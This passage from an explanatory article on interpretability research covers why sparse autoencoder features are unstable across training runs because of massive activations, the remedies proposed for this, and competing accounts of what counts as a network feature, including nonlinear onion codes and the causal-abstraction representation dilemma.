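How badly this affects published SAEs depends on how their makers prepared the activations. Delisle and Tan found a typical ratio between the two scores of 2.1 in Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs from Google, but only 1.03 in OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, which normalise each activation first. When they scored one of the GPT-2 SAEs on unnormalised activations, the ratio was 10.9. Qwen Scope, whose makers left out activations with extreme norms during training, had a typical ratio of 99 on all tokens and about 1.03 without the extreme ones.

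Leaving extreme activations out of training worsens results if the SAE later has to handle them. Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 SAEs without the tokens that have these activations, then ran the model on reconstructions of every token. The loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for standard SAEs.

### Removing the component before training

Delisle and Tan's main remedy keeps the extreme tokens but subtracts each activation's PC1 component before training the SAE. They add the component back before passing the reconstruction to the model, so the model still receives the large values that support its attention sinks.

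The remedy raised the share of matched features in the top 50 from 4–40 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent in the models where important features had recurred less often than others. It also improved reconstruction of the content: the unexplained share fell from 33 to 22 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than a twentieth of its previous value in the other models. On tokens with massive activations, a standard SAE in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B had used about 63 of its 64 features to rebuild PC1, and the remedy frees those features for content.

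The comparison slightly favours the remedy, because the remedy stores the PC1 coefficient in addition to 64 features. With 63 features, the remedy kept 99 per cent of the improvement in Qwen-2.5-7B and 68 to 80 per cent in three other models.

With an existing SAE, researchers can leave features aligned with PC1 out of the importance ranking. This removed at most 4 per cent of the features and gave similar rates of agreement. It also produced more useful rankings for some models. Delisle and Tan chose five of Pythia-1.4B's top 50 features and edited them to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". The edits never worked with the original ranking, but they worked 32 per cent of the time with the filtered one and 38 per cent after retraining without PC1. In Gemma-2-2B, the edits worked about 64 per cent of the time with all three rankings.

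Neither version improved everything. Features were about as useful as before for classifying texts by topic or sentiment. The top features became easier to explain in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, but harder in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

### Penalizing magnitude

The other remedy is to penalise the sum of the coefficients, which is the kind of penalty that causes shrinkage. In the example above, the single aligned feature has a coefficient of 6, while the coefficients in each pair add up to 10, so the penalty favours the single feature. More generally, the coefficients in an exact reconstruction add up to at least the norm of the activation, and their sum equals the norm only if every active feature points in the same direction as the activation.

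Delisle and Tan added β times the sum of the coefficients to the training loss of TopK SAEs for GPT-2. As they raised β from 0 to 0.3, the share of the top 50 features with a match rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent. The SAEs still used about 64 features per token, and the unexplained share of the content stayed at 13.9 per cent. Standard SAEs with an L1 penalty had match rates of at least 95 per cent in all eight models tested.

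Gated SAEs help identify the cause because their sparsity penalty applies only to the gate, a design meant to prevent shrinkage. In GPT-2, only 11 per cent of their top 50 features had a match. Adding a penalty of 0.1 to only the parameters that set the features' strengths raised this to 89 per cent, while adding it to only the encoder weights shared with the gate left it at 10 per cent. Penalising strength therefore makes the important features more reproducible, although it also biases the measurements.

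The loss from this trade varies. The steady reconstruction error in GPT-2 suggests that a β of 0.3 caused little shrinkage there. In Pythia-1.4B, however, raising β to 10 left only eight active features per token and increased the unexplained share of the content from 23 to 54 per cent. Another GPT-2 experiment with a β of 0.3 left almost no active features, which may be because the two GPT-2 experiments scaled the reconstruction error differently. By the earlier formula, a β of 0.3 lowers an isolated coefficient by 0.15 if the error is a sum over GPT-2's 768 entries, but by 115 if it is an average.

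Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a similar trade-off across a whole dictionary. With just over 60 active features per token, 0.3 per cent of the features in an L1-trained SAE for GPT-2 almost never recurred in other runs, compared with 9.8 per cent for a TopK SAE. But the L1 SAE explained less of the variance, 83 per cent compared with 89 per cent.

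A dictionary can also be reproducible without being correct. With the penalty, the number of partly aligned features in GPT-2 rose from 65 to about 1,300, although by the simple argument one feature along PC1 should have replaced the tiles. Partly aligned features still made up most of the top 50, but different runs now learned similar ones. This may be because the penalty is smaller when features merge PC1 with content. To rebuild (3, 4), separate features along the two axes need coefficients that add up to 7, while one feature along (0.6, 0.8) needs a coefficient of only 5. Different runs could therefore learn the same merged feature even if the network treats its two parts separately.

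### Are dictionary features the network's own units?

Massive activations explain much of the instability among the most important features, but not the instability among features as a whole. After Delisle and Tan removed PC1, only 44 to 68 per cent of all features had a match in another run, about the same as before. Between 11 and 28 per cent of the content variance also remained unexplained.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that two SAEs trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, had only 30 per cent of their features in common. Many of the unshared features had clear explanations. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) reached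 a similar conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, where they showed that features in a large SAE often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one.

Unstable features may still reflect something real. When Gerasimov and colleagues compared 96 SAEs for GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs occupied much the same subspace. They reproduced this effect with artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the plane but divided it up differently each time. This suggests that the subspace is more reliable than any one feature within it.

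They also found that removing unstable features did little harm on average. This can still be consistent with the finding that the most important features are unstable, because they removed random samples of unstable features, and tiles make up only about 1 per cent of a dictionary. Removing many features at once also lets some of the remainders disappear together.

The number of unstable features depends on what counts as a match. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two features can have identical directions but never be active on the same input, or perpendicular directions but always be active together. Most of these studies match features by direction, which would count the first pair as the same feature and the second as different.

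This instability is not evidence against the linear account, because PC1 is a well-defined direction with a well-defined coefficient, and the ambiguity arises only when an SAE splits it into tiles. But it weakens claims about individual features. If two runs rebuild the same component from different tiles, the activations give no reason to regard either set as the network's own. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) points out that a method whose results change from run to run cannot reliably recover any true set of features.

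They also prove that agreement on a dictionary does not guarantee agreement on the strengths of its features. Suppose two SAEs both have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and both use two features per input. They can rebuild the activation (1.6, 0.8) in different ways:

- 1·(1, 0) + 1·(0.6, 0.8)
- 1.6·(1, 0) + 0.8·(0, 1)

The first feature has a strength of 1 in one SAE and 1.6 in the other, although the activation and the dictionary are the same. A penalty on magnitude would favour the first SAE's coefficients because they add up to 2 instead of 2.4. That preference comes from the training method and is not evidence of how strongly the network represents the feature.

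## Which nonlinear encodings may count as features

Csordás and colleagues could change one symbol stored in an onion state and usually leave the others intact, so the positions in the list behave like separate parts of the state. But most positions have no usable direction that can be found with linear tools, so calling them features requires a definition that does not mention directions. It is hard to find one that includes the onion code without including almost everything else.

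### Features as the output of an invertible map

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023) defines features very broadly. A researcher applies an invertible map, called a featurizer, to an activation vector, which turns it into a new list of values without losing information. Each value, or group of values, is a proposed feature. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same definition, on the grounds that the raw entries of a vector are not ideal units of analysis.

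Many familiar tools fit this definition. Principal component analysis rotates the axes of the activation space. A linear probe defines a rotation where some new axes span the probe's weights and the rest span the directions it ignores. Csordás and colleagues also define a rotation when they search for position subspaces in GRUs, using a method they adapted from distributed alignment search. An SAE fits only approximately, because its reconstructions are never perfect.

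A featurizer can be nonlinear. For example, it could describe the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, and its angle, about 53 degrees. Changing the length to 10 and mapping back gives (6, 8). Under this featurizer, the length, or norm, is itself a feature.

To test a proposed feature, researchers compare the network with an algorithm it might be using. As in the splicing test on GRUs, they copy the feature's value from a source input to a base input, map the result back to an activation vector, and let the network finish running. If the algorithm has a variable for the symbol at position 2, for example, copying that variable from the list b, a, b into the list a, b, a should make the network output a, a, a. The intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network produces the output the algorithm predicts.

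### The onion featurizer

Csordás and colleagues used this definition to say what the features of an onion code are. Their probe decodes the list from the state h, and the featurizer replaces each decoded symbol with its vector e. It also keeps a remainder r, which is whatever is left of the state after removing those vectors at their proper scales s:

r = h − (s₁ ⊙ e₁ + … + s_L ⊙ e_L)

The features are e₁ to e_L and r. The inverse is a weighted sum:

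h = r + s₁ ⊙ e₁ + … + s_L ⊙ e_L

In the earlier example with scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the state (1.01, 0.1) decomposes into the features a, b, a with a remainder of zero. The slightly disturbed state (1.012, 0.1) gives the same features with a remainder of (0.002, 0).

The featurizer lets a researcher change each position separately. For example, changing position 2 to a and position 3 to b gives (1.1, 0.01) in either order. Csordás and colleagues also showed that their original edit, which adds a scaled difference between two symbol vectors, is equivalent to copying a position's feature from another list, so the success of those edits is also evidence for the featurizer.

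Features are more complicated to define if they include onion encodings. A linear feature is a single vector, whereas the onion featurizer needs a vector for every symbol, a scale for every position, and a trained decoder. Only reading a list from the state is complicated, since writing one into it takes just a weighted sum, as in an SAE.

Csordás and colleagues say that the featurizer loses some information because the probe is only 98 per cent accurate. This seems mistaken if both sums run over all positions (in the paper, one starts at position 2, apparently a misprint). Suppose the probe misreads a, b, a as a, a, a. The remainder becomes (−0.1, 0.1), and adding everything back still gives exactly the original state, (1.01, 0.1). But the error does affect edits to the state. Changing the supposed a at position 2 to b would give (0.91, 0.2), which does not encode any list.

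### With unrestricted maps, almost any algorithm fits

If any invertible map is acceptable, a successful swap may reveal nothing about the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that some featurizer will match any algorithm to any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
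- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

The proof builds a table of answers into the map. Suppose the map turns the activation for input 1 into the pair (1, 1), the activation for input 2 into (2, 2), and so on, so that each half of a pair identifies the input. Copying the first half of input 3's pair into input 1's pair gives (3, 1), which no ordinary input produces. The inverse map must send (3, 1) to some activation, but nothing determines which one, so the researcher can choose an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. Doing this for every mixed pair makes every swap succeed, whatever the network does internally.

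A proof that such a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues tried to train one. In their first task, a small network with three layers of 16 neurons had to decide whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or differed in both. The map was a second neural network, of a type that is invertible by design. When the first network was randomly initialised and untrained, the best of five runs reached an intervention accuracy of over 80 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. An untrained network has no learned algorithm to discover, so much of that accuracy must have come from the map.

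The result was even stronger for language models completing sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to" with the right name. A nonlinear map reached perfect intervention accuracy in untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models cannot do the task, so the experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can.

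On the first task, one of the three algorithms tested stayed near 50 per cent with every map, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for a network that meets its assumptions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map. In practice, flexible maps can match many wrong algorithms but not necessarily all of them.

They call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss features that a network stores in another way, but if any map is allowed, finding one that works can be meaningless. Any solution needs a reason to accept the onion featurizer that does not also apply to a hidden table of answers.

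### Keeping the map linear

Researchers could accept only linear maps. These gave more informative results in the language-model experiment, where they came close to perfect accuracy only once the 410-million-parameter model was fully trained. Sutter, Minder and colleagues were inclined to count this in favour of linear representations but could not justify the intuition formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task.

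Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, have since shown that linear maps can pass the test with spurious features. Suppose a network stores the gender of a sentence's subject in one coordinate, g, and its grammatical number in another, n. The sentence about a man has (g, n) = (−1, −1), and the one about a woman has (1, −1). Both subjects are singular, and the network uses only n to choose between "is" and "are". Now take the features

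u = g and v = n − g

This map is linear and invertible, since g = u and n = u + v. The man's sentence has u = −1 and v = 0, and the woman's has u = 1. Copying u from the woman's sentence into the man's gives u = 1 and v = 0, which maps back to g = 1 and n = 1, so the network now outputs "are". Gender appears to control the verb, but only because the map mixes two coordinates that are separate in the network.

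Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that such features exist whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another steers the output. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In the language model Pythia-1b, they trained a rotation followed by a linear map on only two dimensions, which made gender appear to control the verb.

Their other main example is more worrying because a researcher might well believe it. They looked for a variable in Llama 3.1 8B that records whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. Copying "no carry" into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one. When they deleted the two dimensions involved, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at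 99.12 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so these dimensions may contribute a little, but the model's accuracy barely depends on them. The evidence is not conclusive because language models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

A linear restriction fails in the opposite way for the onion code, because it excludes the features that GRUs with 48 or 64 channels appear to use. Linear interventions had almost no success in those networks. A researcher who insists on linear maps needs a reason that applies to the feature in question, in line with the feature-by-feature approach of Lee and colleagues.

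The gender example suggests also checking whether the activation after a swap resembles the one the network produces for an input with the intended content. The swap in that example gave (1, 1), but the sentence about a woman produces (1, −1). The edit in the onion example passes this check, because it gives exactly the state for a, a, a. Researchers could make the same comparison in trained GRUs.

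### Limiting or pricing complexity

Another option is to allow nonlinear maps but penalize complex ones. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn a task itself instead of revealing what the network encodes. They tried measuring how well a probe could learn random labels, reporting complexity alongside accuracy, and penalizing the length of the probe's description. Sutter, Minder and colleagues point out that researchers never agreed on how to choose a probe.

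A map's complexity can be informative even without a fixed limit on it. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, but maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. The complexity needed for a good match therefore fell as the model learned the task. The best accuracy alone would not show this change, so it is useful to report the simplest map that succeeds.

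The nonlinear onion edit uses about as many parameters as the linear method and succeeds far more often. With 64 channels, its 30 symbol vectors contain 1,920 numbers and its scales another 256, for a total of 2,176. The linear method searches for position subspaces by rotating the same state, which takes 2,016 free parameters, and assigning each rotated axis to a position. However, parameter count is only a crude measure of complexity, and the onion total leaves out the decoder that the complete featurizer needs.

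*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) also recommends giving each variable in the algorithm its own group of features, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and changing several variables at once. It warns that these restrictions reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. The onion featurizer gives each position its own feature, as recommended. But Csordás and colleagues edited only one position at a time, so changing several together would be a useful further test.

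### Demanding success on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion in a limited sense. They grant that a network implements an algorithm even if the map between them is very complicated, because the map lets researchers control the network in the way the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such map explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with untested inputs or after further training.

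This requirement helps exclude maps that store a table of answers, because the table has no useful entry for a new case. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained maps on sentences with one set of names and found that intervention accuracy was low on sentences with different names. The maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test that reused the training names would have missed the problem.

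The onion edits worked on lists outside the training set, which memorising whole lists could not explain. The training set contained a million of the about 20 trillion possible lists of nine symbols, but it would have included all 270 combinations of symbol and position many times. A harder test, closer to the one with unfamiliar names, would leave out some combinations, such as the symbol a at position 5, while fitting the edit. If the onion account is right, edits with the missing combinations should still work, since each symbol has the same vector at every position.

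*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) suggests that the onion featurizer does not transfer unchanged to other networks. It examined how neural models encode the order of phonemes, the individual sounds in a word. The size of each phoneme's contribution fell with its position, as in an onion code, but its direction also changed. A spiral method, which allows for both shrinkage and rotation, did about as well as the onion method over the first few positions. From the fourth position on, the onion method became much less accurate, while the spiral method declined only gradually. These models are easier to reconcile with the linear account because the rotation gives different positions different directions.

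### Allowing only what the network can decode

The remaining option is to require that the network itself could read the proposed feature. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2022) applies this requirement to probes by giving each probe the same structure as the component that would read the information. The last layer of a language model takes dot products, so under this rule its probe should be linear. Other components may justify nonlinear probes.

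They applied the rule to grammar using a probe built like an attention head, which extracted 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits of information about sentence structure from the language model BERT. But none of BERT's own heads produced attention patterns that closely resembled that structure. The rule therefore identifies information a component could read, and researchers still have to show that the component reads it.

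The onion code does well on both counts. The original network has the feedback needed to remove one scaled symbol at a time, so its structure allows this decoding. The network also reproduces the list from the final state with its trained weights, so it must decode the information somehow. That alone does not show that it uses this method, but the successful edits support this explanation.

The map with the hidden table of answers has no such justification, because no component of an untrained Pythia model recovers which inputs a researcher has mixed and then looks up the desired answer. But the rule becomes weak if "component" can mean the entire rest of the network, because many layers together can decode almost anything. The rule also does not exclude the gender example, since an ordinary linear layer could read gender. To exclude it, the rule must also require researchers to show that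 the network connects gender to the verb without help from the map.

The best reason to allow a nonlinear map for the onion code is the network's own decoder. Requiring the map to work on new combinations would guard against overfitting. A linearity requirement alone gives the wrong answer here, and a limit on complexity would be hard to set without knowing what the network can decode.

### Four accounts of what a feature is

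These arguments leave four main views of what features are. The simplest keeps **the linear account unchanged**. Its supporters can point out that it already allows magnitude to represent intensity, that it makes a network's weights interpretable, and that most of the evidence from large language models fits it. They can also accommodate the onion code if its vectors differ slightly in direction, although linear tools cannot separate those vectors in practice.

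A second view adds **the norm as an extra variable**. This is attractive because two tokens with the same direction but different norms respond differently to later updates in a transformer. The length-and-angle featurizer makes the norm a separate feature that researchers can change on its own. However, the linear account already distinguishes such tokens, so the extra variable mainly helps a direction-only account. It also does not help with the onion code, where the sequences "a, b, a" and "b, a, b" have the states (1.01, 0.1) and (0.1, 1.01), which have the same norm.

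The third view describes **regions of activation space**. The polytopes discussed earlier are regions within which the same neurons are on. They suit networks with sharp thresholds better than GRUs, whose gates and candidate states change smoothly. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, proposed a more flexible version. They describe each activation by the centre of a region plus an offset along a few directions that are specific to that region:

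h = μ + Wz + noise

Here μ is the centre, the columns of W are the local directions, and z specifies how far to move along each one. A centre is a location, so its distance from the origin matters. Regions centred at (1, 0) and (3, 0) could have different meanings, although both centres lie in the same direction from the origin. This would contradict the linear account's claim that scaling changes only intensity.

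Up to 32,000 regions, each with ten local directions, were fitted to activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Moving an activation towards a region's centre steered the model better than SAE features did in most settings. On tests of locating causal variables, regions outperformed a strong supervised method on five of eight tasks. These results support using regions as a practical tool, but they do not show that magnitude distinguishes the regions, because their centres can also differ in direction.

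Regions can describe an onion code only to a limited extent. With two symbols, a and b, one region could contain the lists that start with a and another the lists that start with b. Subtracting a region's centre removes the outer layer, and a linear probe can then read position 2. Reading position 3 requires smaller regions inside these. With 30 symbols, separating the first three positions takes 30³ = 27,000 regions, and separating all nine would take about 20 trillion. Describing the code by regions also leaves out that a symbol has the same vector at every position.

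On the fourth view, something is a feature only **relative to a stated class of maps**. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the right class may differ between kinds of network, tasks and purposes. If the class includes peeling, the onion code has one feature for each position. For transformers, the class could include normalisation, because every block applies it. The ratio through which confidence neurons work would then count as a feature, but this would not make the absolute norm a feature that a single block can read.

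| | Linear account | Linear account plus norm | Regions | Stated class of maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onion code | Many vectors that linear tools cannot separate | No improvement, since different lists can share a norm | Regions nested inside regions | One feature per position, if peeling is allowed |
| Massive activations | One direction with a huge coefficient | The norm also marks the affected tokens | A distant region with little variation | A linear map is enough |
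| Confidence neurons | A direction for uncertainty that acts through the divisor | The norm alone does not determine confidence | Movement within or between regions | A ratio, if normalisation is allowed |
| Shrinkage | Coefficients that are too small | Reconstructed norms that are too small as well | An SAE error, though estimated offsets can shrink too | An SAE that fails to restore the activation |

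The measuring tool causes shrinkage, so shrinkage is not evidence for any of the four views. The region method also shrinks offsets, because it treats part of each one as noise. For example, with one local direction of length one and a noise variance of 0.25, it reconstructs an offset of 1 as 0.8. Unlike standard SAEs, it shrinks every offset along that direction by the same proportion.

The views differ most over the onion code. The fourth view describes it best, but only if researchers choose the class of maps before they see which map succeeds, and justify the choice by how the network works. Otherwise they could keep enlarging the class until they found the algorithm they hoped for.
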